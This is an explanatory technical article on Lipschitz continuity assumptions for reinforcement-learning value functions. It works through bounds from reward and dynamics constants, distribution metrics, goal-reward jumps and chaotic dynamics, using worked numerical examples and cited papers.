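# Lipschitz continuity as a smoothness assumption for learned value functions

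## Value functions, distance and the Lipschitz condition

A function is Lipschitz continuous if, when its input moves by some distance, its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward, researchers often assume this of the value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The assumption lets them use values measured at a few states to bound the values at states in between. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) assumes a Lipschitz value function, and *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026) argues that problems with continuous states and actions can be tackled only under some continuity condition.

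### Predicting future reward

The agent acts in a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ below 1. A reward is multiplied by γ for each step it lies in the future. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

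Suppose a point robot moves in a round room four metres in radius, with a charger at the centre. The state is the robot's position, and an action is a move of up to half a metre in any direction. The reward at each step is minus the robot's current distance from the charger in metres, so it is −2 two metres out and 0 at the charger. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The value function V of a policy gives, for each state, the expected discounted sum of future rewards when the agent starts there and follows the policy. The Q-function gives the expected discounted sum when the agent starts in a given state, takes a given first action and then follows the policy. The best policy in the round room is to head straight for the charger. Starting two metres away, the robot receives rewards of −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, then zeros, so the value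 of that starting state is −2 − 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.81 × 1 − 0.729 × 0.5, or about −4.52.

There is a shortcut that avoids adding up the whole future. The value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state s′, a relation known as the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

The value at 1.5 metres is −2.81, and −2 + 0.9 × (−2.81) gives −4.52 again, up to rounding. For the best policy, the corresponding equation for Q contains a maximum over next actions: Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ].

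A learner does not know V, so it puts its own current estimate on the right-hand side. The observed reward plus γ times the learner's prediction for the next state is called a bootstrapped target. Suppose the robot's network currently predicts −2.0 at 1.5 metres. The target for two metres is then −3.8, but the correct value is −4.52. The error in the next state's prediction is multiplied by γ and enters the training data.

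The learner also has to predict values at states it has never visited. In a continuous room, the robot almost never stands on exactly the same point twice, so a table of values at past positions would almost never contain the one it needs. Untried actions need predictions too. Q-learning, which Asadi (2020) describes in *Smoothness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Action Spaces*, uses a target that includes the maximum estimated Q over all actions at the next state, even those the robot has never taken there. From early on, training therefore uses predictions with no data behind them, which have to rest on some assumption about the shape of the function.

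### The condition and the cone

The claim that nearby states have similar values has no meaning until "nearby" is defined. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) lists a metric among its basic assumptions because extrapolating from a state to its neighbours requires a notion of distance. A metric d assigns to each pair of states a nonnegative number that is zero only when the two states are the same, does not depend on their order, and never exceeds the sum of their distances to any third state.

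The value function is Lipschitz with constant L if, for every pair of states,

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

If some L satisfies this, every larger number does too. The smallest one that works is the true constant:

L* = sup |V(s) − V(s′)| / d(s, s′)

where "sup" is the least number that none of these ratios exceeds. In plain terms, L* is the steepest slope of any line that joins two points on the graph of V. If the slopes grow without limit, L* is infinite. This happens wherever V jumps, and Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, argue that jumps are common.

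The robot's value function has no jumps. If the robot needs n steps to reach the charger, starting slightly farther out makes each of the n rewards on the way slightly worse, so the slope is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, with n terms. The slope is 1 per metre within half a metre of the charger and greatest in the outermost ring, eight steps away, where it gives the Lipschitz constant L* = 5.70 per metre.

A single known value now restricts V everywhere. Draw the graph of V with distance from the charger on the horizontal axis, mark the known point, and rule two lines through it with slopes L and −L. The graph has to stay in the two wedges that open to the left and right. When the state is a position in the plane, the graph is a surface and the lines become two cones, one opening upward from the known point and one downward, with the surface confined to the space between them. Each further known point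 adds its own pair of cones. At any state the tightest upper limit is the lowest of the ceilings and the tightest lower limit is the highest of the floors:

max over i of [ V(sᵢ) − L · d(s, sᵢ) ] ≤ V(s) ≤ min over i of [ V(sᵢ) + L · d(s, sᵢ) ]

Suppose we know that V is −1.45 at one metre from the charger and −4.52 at two metres on the same radius. With L = 5.70, the value at the midpoint must lie between −4.30 and −1.68, and the correct value, −2.81, is in that interval. The interval is wide because a single constant has to cover the steepest part of the room, and these points lie in a gentler part.

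### Between continuity and differentiability

For a differentiable function on a convex domain, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant is the size of the largest gradient. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) contains a short proof. Along the straight line from x to y, the function's total change is the sum of its changes over small steps, and each of these is at most the largest gradient times the length of the step. Conversely, a small enough step from the steepest point in the steepest direction gives a slope as close to the largest gradient as one likes. How the gradient is measured depends on how distance is measured. Under straight-line distance, the gradient's size is its ordinary length. If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, it is the sum of the absolute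 partial derivatives.

A Lipschitz function need not be differentiable everywhere. The slope of the robot's V changes abruptly every half metre, where the number of steps to the charger goes up by one, so V has no gradient at those points. In ordinary space, the points where a Lipschitz function has no gradient form a set of zero volume.

The Lipschitz condition is stronger than continuity, which guarantees that small enough moves produce small changes but doesn't limit how fast the function changes. The square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but the line joining its graph at 0 and x has slope 1/√x, which is 10 at x = 0.01 and 100 at x = 0.0001, so no finite constant works. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) places a local Lipschitz condition between the two. It requires a finite constant in some neighbourhood of each point,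 and the constant may differ from point to point. The function x² meets this local condition on the whole number line, although no single constant works for the whole line.

Hölder continuity is the weaker relative that deals with the square root. It requires

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ C · d(s, s′)^α

for some exponent α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the Lipschitz condition, and smaller exponents admit rougher functions. The square root satisfies it with α = ½ and C = 1. The weaker condition gives weaker limits: at α = ½ a known point has to be four times closer to make the bound half as wide.

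### Units, metrics and walls

A Lipschitz constant has units, in the robot's case reward per metre. Recording positions in centimetres changes the constant from 5.70 to 0.057, but the cones stay the same because every distance is numerically a hundred times larger. Doubling all rewards doubles V and therefore the constant. A statement such as "L = 5" is uninformative without the metric and the scale of the rewards.

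Rescaling only one coordinate does more damage. *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* (2019) mentions robot states made of positions, velocities and accelerations, and takes the distance between states as given. In practice, someone has to decide how many metres per second count as one metre. Suppose V = 4p + 0.5u, with position p in metres and speed u in metres per second. Under straight-line distance, the Lipschitz constant is √(4² + 0.5²), or about 4.03. A move of one metre changes V by 4, and the bound permits 4.03. If p is recorded in centimetres instead, the constant drops to about 0.50, but the same move now has length 100. The bound then permits a change of about 50, which makes it twelve times looser for the same function.

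Q-functions similarly require choosing a distance, in this case between state-action pairs. *Smooth Kernels* adds the distance between the states to the distance between the actions. Gottesman and colleagues multiply the action distance by a freely chosen weight C before adding it. If Q changes by at most L_S per unit of state distance and L_A per unit of action distance, its Lipschitz constant under the weighted metric is the larger of L_S and L_A/C. A large C makes the constant smaller and puts different actions farther apart.

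How restrictive the Lipschitz condition is depends on the metric, as two extreme examples from Le Lan and colleagues show. Under the first metric, any two different states are at distance 1. Every bounded function is then Lipschitz, with a constant equal to its range, so knowing V at one state restricts V at other states no more than the range already does. Under the second, all states are at distance 0, so only constant functions are Lipschitz, and value functions are almost never constant.

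This matters most in practice near walls. *Geodesic Gaussian kernels for value function approximation* (Sugiyama, Hachiya and colleagues, 2008) uses a grid world in which a wall separates two rooms. The agent receives +1 on reaching the goal, and γ is 0.9. A cell two steps from the goal is worth 0.9, and a cell twenty steps away is worth about 0.14. If those two cells are on opposite faces of the wall, they are neighbours in straight-line distance, but their values differ by 0.76. Along the corridors, no single step changes the value by more than 0.1. In a continuous room with a wall one centimetre thick, the same difference would require a Lipschitz constant of about 76 per metre, and a thinner wall would require a larger one, even though the gradient can stay small everywhere the robot can stand. The largest-gradient rule fails here because the straight line between the two points runs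 through the wall, which makes the domain non-convex.

The mismatch affects learning. When Sugiyama and colleagues approximated the value function with bell-shaped functions of straight-line distance, the tails of these functions extended through the wall and smoothed out the drop in value, so the resulting policy made errors beside the wall. Using shortest-path distance avoided this. More recent work on reaching goals also accounts for obstacles. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning from Sub-Optimal Data on Metric Spaces* (2024) requires values in a maze to follow the distance to the goal within the maze, and *Mollified Value Learning* (2026) identifies the optimal value with the shortest feasible path. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes only the local version of the condition, and only in the part of the space free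 of obstacles. Gottesman and colleagues argue that the usual assumption is less about the Q-function than about whether the metric reflects how the agent can move. The wall example supports this, since switching from straight-line to shortest-path distance makes a huge Lipschitz constant small without changing the rewards or the policy.

### True constant, network constant and sample slope

People use "the Lipschitz constant" for several different numbers, which causes much confusion. The true constant L* is a property of the actual value function, so it depends on the environment, the policy and the metric. In the round room it is 5.70 per metre whether or not anyone has collected data.

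A sample slope is the difference between two observed values divided by the distance between their states. Measuring V at 1, 1.5 and 2 metres along one radius gives slopes of 2.71, 3.44 and 3.07. The largest, 3.44, is far below 5.70 because none of the measurements comes from the outer ring. A sample slope can never exceed L* when the observed values are exact, but noise can push it higher. If two states lie a centimetre apart and noise alone makes their observed values differ by 0.1, the slope is 10 per metre. Bootstrapped targets contain the learner's own errors, which can inflate slopes in the same way.

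The network constant is the smallest Lipschitz constant of the trained approximation. A network that fits the three measurements exactly and continues outward in a straight line at its last slope can have a constant as low as 3.44, and at the edge of the room it predicts −11.4, where the correct value is −14.4. Another network could fit the same three points with a narrow spike between two of them and have a constant in the thousands. An exact fit guarantees only that the network constant is at least the largest sample slope.

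Unlike the true constant L*, the network constant depends only on weights that the engineer can inspect. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) covers networks of rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, and its constant is the largest gradient in any piece. That piece is hard to find, and *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) obtains only a lower bound by evaluating gradients at finitely many inputs. Even the exact network constant would not determine L*. A rectified-linear network with finite weights has a finite constant even when it is trained on a value function that jumps, so capping the network constant at 10 does not show whether the true constant is below 10.

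### Distances between distributions

The Lipschitz condition also applies to functions whose outputs are not numbers, as long as there is a metric on the outputs. For example, the rule for the next state outputs a probability distribution, and two metrics on distributions are in common use. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) compare a process that adds or subtracts c₁ at random with one that adds or subtracts c₂, and the Wasserstein distance between the outcomes is |c₁ − c₂|. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the same comparison, it equals its maximum of 1 whenever the two sets of outcomes do not overlap,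 no matter how far apart they are.

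## How rewards and dynamics determine the constant

Nobody knows the true constant L* before learning the value function. The rewards and the dynamics are often easier to inspect, and two constants that describe them put a ceiling on L*. The reward constant L_r limits how fast the reward changes with the state. For every action a,

|r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| ≤ L_r · d(s, s′)

The dynamics constant L_P does the same for P(s, a), the distribution of next states, using the Wasserstein distance W:

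W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ≤ L_P · d(s, s′)

In a deterministic system, W is the distance between the two next states, so L_P = 1.01 means that two copies of the system that take the same action end the step at most 1% farther apart than they began.

### One Bellman update at a time

Start with any estimate of the value function that has Lipschitz constant L, and put it on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to compute a new one. Compare two states a distance d apart under the same action. The immediate rewards differ by at most L_r · d. The next-state distributions are at most L_P · d apart, so some plan turns one into the other by moving probability an average distance of at most L_P · d. Moving probability by a distance x changes the value at its location by at most L · x, so the expected next values differ by at most L · L_P · d. After discounting, the new Q-function changes with the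 state at a rate of at most

L_r + γ L_P L

Taking the maximum over actions to get V from Q doesn't raise the constant. If a is the best action at s, an agent that takes a at s′ does worse than the agent at s by at most the constant times d. The best action at s′ is at least as good as a, so V(s′) can be lower than V(s) by at most this amount. Swapping the two states gives the same limit in the other direction.

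Copying fails if a is not available at s′. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* therefore also requires that, for any action at one state, every other state has an action that differs from it by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. This holds automatically when every state has the same actions, as is usual in reinforcement learning.

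Now repeat the update, starting from an estimate of zero everywhere, which has constant 0. After one, two and three updates the constant is at most L_r, L_r(1 + γL_P) and L_r(1 + γL_P + (γL_P)²). If γL_P is below 1, this geometric series converges, and

L* ≤ L_r / (1 − γ L_P)

The estimates converge to the true value function because each update shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. A bound on the estimates' slopes also applies to their limit. *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu and Yu, 2026) gives the full induction, with costs in place of rewards, starting from an arbitrary finite constant. That constant's contribution shrinks by a factor of γL_P per update, so it has no effect on the limit.

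For the point robot in the round room, L_r is 1 because the reward is minus the distance to the charger. L_P is also 1 because two robots that make the same move stay equally far apart, unless the wall pushes them closer together. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives 10 per metre, while the true constant is 5.70. The formula is loose here because it allows for the two robots staying apart forever, whereas both reach the charger within eight steps and receive equal rewards from then on.

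Conditions of this kind are older than deep reinforcement learning. Hinderer (2005), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Value Functions in Markovian Decision Processes*, measured the influence of the transition law with the Kantorovich metric, also called the Wasserstein distance. The paper uses the Hausdorff metric for the sets of available actions, which is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. It also applies the results to Bertsekas's 1975 discretisation algorithm.

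In *DeepMDP*, Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) applied the formulation of Hinderer and of Asadi and colleagues to environment models learned by neural networks. Papers from 2026 still assume that γL_P is below 1. Zhu and Yu use this condition to analyse learning from a fixed dataset. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) imposes it on a family of gradually changing decision processes, so that one Lipschitz constant holds for all their optimal value functions.

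### Following a fixed policy

The formula bounds the optimal value function without assuming anything about the optimal policy, which may turn left at one point and right at a neighboring one. The copying argument doesn't work for any other policy, because the agent at s′ has to do what the policy prescribes there, so the smoothness of the policy also matters.

Let L_π be the policy's own Lipschitz constant, so that moving the state by d moves the distribution of actions by at most L_π · d. Reward and dynamics now need separate constants for changes in the state (superscript s) and in the action (superscript a). A move of d changes the next-state distribution directly by up to L_P^s · d, and through the altered action by up to another L_P^a · L_π · d. The reward changes in the same two ways. One Bellman update therefore turns a constant L into

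L_r^s + L_π L_r^a + γ (L_P^s + L_π L_P^a) L

Repeating the update gives a finite limit when γ(L_P^s + L_π L_P^a) is below 1. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) uses one constant for both states and actions, so the condition becomes γL_P(1 + L_π) < 1. The bound on the Q-function's Lipschitz constant is then L_r / (1 − γL_P(1 + L_π)). They credit this result to a 2010 paper by Rachelson and Lagoudakis.

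Adding the two effects can be very pessimistic. In the round room, the best policy is to head straight for the charger. Shifting the robot by a centimetre shifts its prescribed move by at most a centimetre, so L_π is 1. The two dynamics constants are also 1, so the sum is 2. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 1.8, which is above 1, so there is no finite bound, even though the policy's value function has a constant of 5.70. Adding the effects allows for the change in action pushing two robots farther apart, but two robots that both head for the charger never get farther apart.

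A better method treats the policy and environment as a single system and measures how far apart that system moves two nearby states. Gelada and colleagues do this for general policies, as do Harder and Peitz (2024) in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*. In the round room, the combined system has constant 1, so the bound is again 10. But this constant has to be recomputed whenever the policy changes, which happens continually during training.

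### How much a one per cent error matters

Because the denominator is 1 − γL_P, the bound is very sensitive to L_P when γ is close to 1, as it usually is. The table uses L_r = 1 and γ = 0.99. Its last column sums only the first 1,000 terms of the series, which gives the bound for a task that ends after 1,000 steps.

| L_P | γL_P | Bound on L*, endless task | Bound on L*, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
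| 0.9 | 0.891 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.005 | 0.99495 | 198 | 197 |
| 1.01 | 0.9999 | 10,000 | 952 |
| 1.02 | 1.0098 | none | 1.75 million |

Raising L_P from 1 to 1.01 makes the endless-task bound a hundred times larger, and raising it another 1% eliminates the bound. An engineer who knows L_P to within 1% may therefore not know whether the bound is 100, 10,000, or nonexistent. An error in L_r matters far less, because the bound is proportional to L_r.

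Maran and colleagues show that no proof can give a less fragile formula from L_r, L_P and γ alone. In their example, the state is a number between −1 and 1, there is only one action, the reward is L_r · s, and the next state is L_P · s, clipped to stay in the interval. With L_r = 1, L_P = 1.15 and γ = 0.75, the formula gives 7.27, which is exactly the slope of V at zero. Two copies of the system that start close enough to zero move apart by 15% per step, for as many steps as one likes, before the clipping stops them. With γ = 0.9, γL_P is 1.035 and the slope at zero is infinite.

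The same denominator appears in robot safety. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, study a value function that tracks how close the system will come to failure instead of adding up rewards. They start from a margin function, which is positive at safe states and negative at failed ones. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L_ℓ and γL_P is below 1, the constant of the safety value function is at most

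L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_P) }

The numerator 1 − γ comes from the weight their equation puts on the current margin. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 1 for any L_P up to 1, about 2 at L_P = 1.005, and 100 at L_P = 1.01.

The practical problem for Nakamura and colleagues was L_ℓ. Earlier safety filters learned the margin by classifying states as safe or failed, so the margin has a near-vertical step at the boundary and the value function jumps there. Nakamura and colleagues trained a smoother margin and added data from the robot's ordinary task policy to the value function's training. Together, these changes raised the rate of safe task completion on a real robot arm from 38% to 80%.

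### Episodes of fixed length

Many tasks end after a set number of steps, H, and do not discount rewards. The series then has only H terms:

L* ≤ L_r (1 + L_P + L_P² + … + L_P^(H−1))

*Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2021) and *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) both derive sums of this form for the optimal Q-function. The sum is finite for any L_P, so, as Gelada and colleagues remark, the condition on γL_P is unnecessary when episodes end after a finite time.

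A finite constant can still be too large to be useful. With L_r = 1 and H = 100, the sum is 100 at L_P = 1, about 312 at L_P = 1.02 and about 138,000 at L_P = 1.1. At L_P = 2, it exceeds 10¹⁵ within fifty steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values over 100 steps lie between 0 and 100, so a constant of 138,000 limits the difference between two states' values only if the states are less than a thousandth of a unit apart.

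The size of the constant affects the algorithm as well as the proof. Domingues and colleagues' algorithm takes L_r and L_P as inputs and uses the resulting constant to make optimistic estimates for new state-action pairs. It does this by taking the value of a past pair and adding the constant times the distance between the two pairs. If the constant is enormous, these estimates are at least as high as the largest possible return almost everywhere, and the agent learns nothing about a new pair from its neighbours.

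### A second route, through total variation

If the transitions are random enough, a different argument needs no condition on γL_P. Suppose that moving the state by d changes the next-state distribution by at most L_TV · d in total variation distance. If two distributions differ by p in total variation, turning one into the other means moving a fraction p of the probability. However far it moves, its value can change by no more than the gap between the highest and lowest values of V. Applying this once to the true value function gives

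L* ≤ L_r + γ · (max V − min V) · L_TV

The Lipschitz constant of V does not appear on the right-hand side, so there is no recursion to iterate and no series that could diverge. If the rewards are bounded, the range of V is finite, because it is at most the range of the rewards divided by 1 − γ.

In episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the range of V is at most H, so the bound grows in proportion to H instead of exponentially. *Adaptive Discretization* obtains 2 · L_TV · H + L_r. The factor 2 comes from bounding the absolute value of V and can be avoided by bounding its range instead. The argument also works without discounting or a time limit if V is bounded for some other reason. In *Anytime Guarantees*, the value is the probability of ever reaching a target, which lies between 0 and 1, so the Lipschitz constant of the state-action values is at most L_TV.

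Gaussian noise is the standard way to meet the requirement. Suppose the next state is a deterministic function of state and action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Two such Gaussians whose centres are x apart differ by at most about 0.4 · x/σ in total variation, so L_TV is about 0.4 · L_P/σ. With L_r = 1 and γ = 0.99 as in the table, rewards between 0 and 1, and σ = 0.1, the total variation bound is 396 at L_P = 1 and 404 at L_P = 1.02. The Wasserstein bound is 100 at L_P = 1 and does not exist at L_P = 1.02. The total variation bound is looser than the Wasserstein bound when γL_P is comfortably below 1 and more useful when γL_P is near or above 1, and a small error in L_P barely changes it.

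*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses the same argument to show that Q changes smoothly with the action in a control task with Gaussian noise. The argument relies only on the facts that V is bounded and that the difference of two Gaussian densities has a bounded derivative on a bounded set of actions.

Deterministic dynamics are generally not Lipschitz in total variation distance. If two states lead with certainty to different next states, the outcomes do not overlap, so their total variation distance is 1 however close the starting states are. The ratio of this distance to the distance between the starting states therefore grows without limit as the starting states get closer. Domingues and colleagues give smooth deterministic systems as their example of dynamics that are Lipschitz in Wasserstein distance but not in total variation.

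Nearly deterministic systems technically satisfy the condition, but the resulting bound is too large to be useful. With σ = 0.001 in the example above, the bound rises from 396 to about 39,500. Noise also has to affect every coordinate. If it disturbs a robot's position but not its heading, two next-state distributions with different headings still have a total variation distance of 1.

### Which systems meet the condition

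The Wasserstein route requires two copies of the system that take the same actions to separate by a factor of less than 1/γ per step, which is 1.0101 when γ is 0.99. Maran and colleagues call their version of the condition, which includes the policy, "very demanding and often unrealistic". It holds only if γ is far below 1, which practitioners rarely choose, or L_P is below 1, or the policy hardly reacts to the state. An L_P below 1 means that any two copies converge exponentially when they take the same actions. Very few robots behave this way, but a heated room does, because its temperature drifts towards the temperature outdoors.

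Even a frictionless cart on a straight track is a borderline case. Its state is a position and a velocity, and at 50 steps per second each step adds 0.02 times the velocity to the position. If a velocity difference of one metre per second counts as much as a position difference of one metre, L_P is 1.01005, and with γ = 0.99 and L_r = 1 the bound is about 19,800. But two carts with slightly different velocities separate at a constant speed, not exponentially, and adding up their separation step by step gives a bound below 300. The formula overshoots because it applies the worst-case growth of a single step at every step, as if the carts were in the worst possible arrangement each time.

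Changing the metric so that a velocity difference of one metre per second counts as much as a position difference of four metres lowers L_P to about 1.0025 and the bound to about 133 per unit of the new distance. This is equivalent to about 133 per metre of position and 532 per metre per second of velocity.

Such rescaling does not help when the system is unstable. Zhu and Yu test their method with γ = 0.99 on a noisy version of CartPole, a standard benchmark in which a cart must keep a hinged pole upright. At the benchmark's usual settings, the gap between two nearly upright poles that receive the same pushes can grow by about 8% per step, whatever units are used for the coordinates. This makes γL_P at least 1.07, so the paper's propositions do not cover this experiment. Total variation doesn't help either, because the noise affects only the cart's position. The method still outperformed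 a baseline that ignored errors in the predicted next state.

Shorter time steps would not solve the problem. They bring the growth per step closer to 1, but γ must also move closer to 1 for the agent to look equally far ahead in seconds. *On the stability of Lipschitz continuous control problems* (2024) states the condition in continuous time, where the discount rate must exceed the Lipschitz constant of the function that gives the state's rate of change. For CartPole, the discount rate is about 0.5 per second, but small tilts grow at a rate of about 4 per second. Chaotic systems are worse still. Harder and Peitz use the logistic map, which sends x to 4x(1 − x) and can stretch small distances fourfold in one step, so γ would have to be below 0.25.

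Contact and impact, such as a gripper touching an object or a walking robot's foot landing, can make L_P very large. Suppose two balls fall at 2 metres per second, one a millimetre above the other, and the time step ends just after the lower ball bounces. The lower ball now moves up at 1.6 metres per second while the upper one still falls at 2. The one-millimetre gap has produced a velocity difference of 3.6 metres per second, a ratio of 3,600 if one metre per second counts as one metre. A smaller initial gap gives a larger ratio, so L_P is infinite for a perfectly rigid floor. Simulators that model the floor as a stiff spring have a finite L_P, which increases with the spring's stiffness.

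The value function need not be steep when L_P is large. The second ball bounces an instant later, and the two move almost together again. If the reward depends only on height, their values are nearly equal throughout. In CartPole, the condition compares two poles that receive the same pushes, but a good controller pushes each pole according to its own tilt and brings both back to upright. Gelada and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is "relatively strong" and that the futures of nearby states need not diverge when it fails.

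*Anytime Guarantees* contains an extreme case. States and actions are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the target is state 1. An action larger than the current state takes the system to 1, a smaller one takes it to 0, and an equal one leaves it in place. Under the action 0.5, states just below and just above 0.5 end up at opposite ends of the interval, so both L_P and the total variation constant are infinite. But action 1 leads to the target from every state, so the probability of reaching it is 1 everywhere and the true constant is 0.

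## Value functions with jumps or unbounded slopes

The true Lipschitz constant L* can be infinite even in simple environments. A reward for reaching a goal makes the value function jump. Trajectories that separate quickly can produce a continuous value function whose slopes grow without limit.

### Goal rewards produce a staircase

In navigation and robotics, designers often reward the agent only for reaching a goal. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2023, the published version of their 2021 paper) uses a swimmer in a river to show how this affects V. The state s is the swimmer's position between −1 and 1, starting at 0. At each step the swimmer chooses a stroke a, and the current c pushes back, so the next position is s + a − c. The episode ends with a small reward at the left end or a larger one at the right end.

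Suppose that the strongest stroke is 0.1, the current is 0.05, the reward on the right is 1 and γ is 0.9. If the reward on the left is negligible, the best policy is to swim right as hard as possible, which gains 0.05 per step. The number of steps to the goal is

n = ⌈(1 − s) / 0.05⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The reward arrives on the last step, so V*(s) = γ^(n−1). (The formula printed in the paper has n in the exponent, which treats the reward as arriving one step later and makes every value smaller by a factor of γ.)

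V* is a step function, equal to 1 from position 0.95 onwards, 0.9 between 0.90 and 0.95, and 0.81 between 0.85 and 0.90. A swimmer at 0.90 arrives in exactly two steps, but one at 0.8999 falls just short and needs a third. The line joining these two points has slope 900. If the swimmers are a millionth apart, the slope is 90,000, and it grows without bound as the gap shrinks, so L* is infinite. Q* also jumps when the action changes. At position 0.96, a stroke of 0.09 just reaches the goal and is worth 1, while a slightly weaker stroke is worth 0.9.

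The jumps in the value function come from the reward, which is discontinuous at the goal line. The dynamics don't cause them, because two swimmers who make the same stroke stay equally far apart, so the dynamics constant L_P is 1, as it was in the round room. The Bellman equation copies the reward's jump to the point one full stroke away, then to the point two strokes away, and so on, multiplying it by γ each time. The robot in the round room also needed a whole number of steps, but its value function had only kinks, because the penalty for an extra step from just short of the charger was almost zero.

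Gottesman and colleagues argue that jumps are the norm in tasks of this kind. In any deterministic task with continuous states that ends at a goal, some region surrounds the goal from which the agent can finish in one step. States inside the region are worth the full reward r, and states just outside are worth at most γr. They infer this from the structure of such tasks rather than from a survey, and the argument does not cover rewards that change gradually with distance. Shorter time steps make the jumps smaller but leave L* infinite. If the swimmer gains 0.005 per step and γ rises to 0.9895 to match, each jump is about 1% of the value instead of 10%.

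### How large a jump can be

Although no Lipschitz constant exists, Gottesman and colleagues can still limit the size of the jumps. They assume that the agent can travel between any two states up to some distance d_min apart in at most k steps. Take two such states with values V_high and V_low. An agent in the worse state can walk to the better one and then behave optimally. In the worst case it receives the lowest possible reward, r_min, at each of the k steps, so

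V_low ≥ r_min (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ) + γ^k V_high

Subtracting both sides from V_high gives

V_high − V_low ≤ (1 − γ^k) · (V_high − r_min / (1 − γ))

In the river, the swimmer can travel between any two points up to 0.05 apart in one step, and the lowest reward is 0. The bound is therefore 0.1 · V_high. The staircase reaches this bound at every jump, with V* falling by 0.1 from a value of 1 and by 0.09 from 0.9.

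The argument still holds if each attempt fails with probability p but leaves the agent close enough to try again, with the factor 1 − γ^k replaced by (1 − γ^k) / (1 − pγ^k). In the river, a 20% failure rate raises the limit from 10% to about 12% of V_high. The paper states its bound for Q*, but the proof assumes the agent can choose its first action freely, so the result holds for V*. The values of two actions at the same state can differ by much more. At position 0.96, for example, the strongest stroke to the right is worth 1 and the strongest to the left about 0.66.

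The bound depends on the agent being able to get from the worse state to the better one. A robot at the edge of a cliff is a centimetre away from a robot that has just gone over, but the second robot can't climb back. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) describes a similar case, a system that can settle into either of two separate regions. If one step decides which region it enters, two states on either side of the boundary lead to different regions, however close they are. If the returns from the two states are +100 and −100, V jumps by 200 at the boundary.

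### Noise replaces jumps with steep slopes

Random transitions remove the jumps, because a small change in position then changes only the probability of reaching the goal on the next step. Gottesman and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3% of the strongest stroke, which is 0.003 in the river above. The staircase-shaped value function became continuous, but its steepest slope was still much larger than its overall rate of change.

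The total variation argument bounds the slope of V. Let the worth of a next position be 1 if it is past the goal line and γV otherwise, which includes the goal reward and so removes the need for a separate reward term. The worth ranges from 0 to 1, and moving the swimmer by d changes the distribution of next positions by at most about 0.4 · d/0.003 in total variation. The slope of V is therefore at most about 130.

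The actual slope is smaller, since the worth falls only from 1 to 0.9 at the goal line. Smoothing this jump of 0.1 with this noise produces a slope of about 13 at position 0.95. Near the goal, V falls by about 0.1 for every 0.05 of distance, an average slope of 2. The steepest slope is more than six times that, and reducing the noise to a tenth makes it ten times steeper. L* is now finite, but its size depends mostly on the noise level, so it is a poor measure of how V changes along the river.

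Noise also complicates the bound on jumps, because an agent with continuous noise has zero probability of reaching any exact state. Gottesman and colleagues instead require the agent to reach a small ball around the state, and they assume that V varies by at most a fixed amount within the ball. They concede that this assumption resembles the local smoothness assumptions they criticise, but it is still weaker than a Lipschitz condition because V may jump inside the ball.

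### Trajectories that separate faster than discounting

Now suppose there is no goal reward, and the reward, the policy and deterministic dynamics are all continuous. If rewards are also bounded, V cannot jump. The discounted sum over the first T steps changes continuously with the starting state, and all later rewards together can change V by at most an amount proportional to γ^T, which goes to zero as T grows. But the slopes of V can still grow without limit.

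The relevant measure is the Lyapunov exponent λ, which gives the rate at which nearby trajectories separate. Start two copies of the system a tiny distance δ apart and let both follow the same policy. If the gap after t steps is roughly δ · e^(λt), the exponent is λ. Formally,

λ = lim sup (1/t) · log( gap after t steps / δ )

where δ goes to 0 first and t then goes to infinity. The maximal exponent, which is meant here, uses the direction of fastest growth. A gap that grows by 10% per step has λ = log 1.1, or about 0.095. If λ is negative, nearby trajectories converge.

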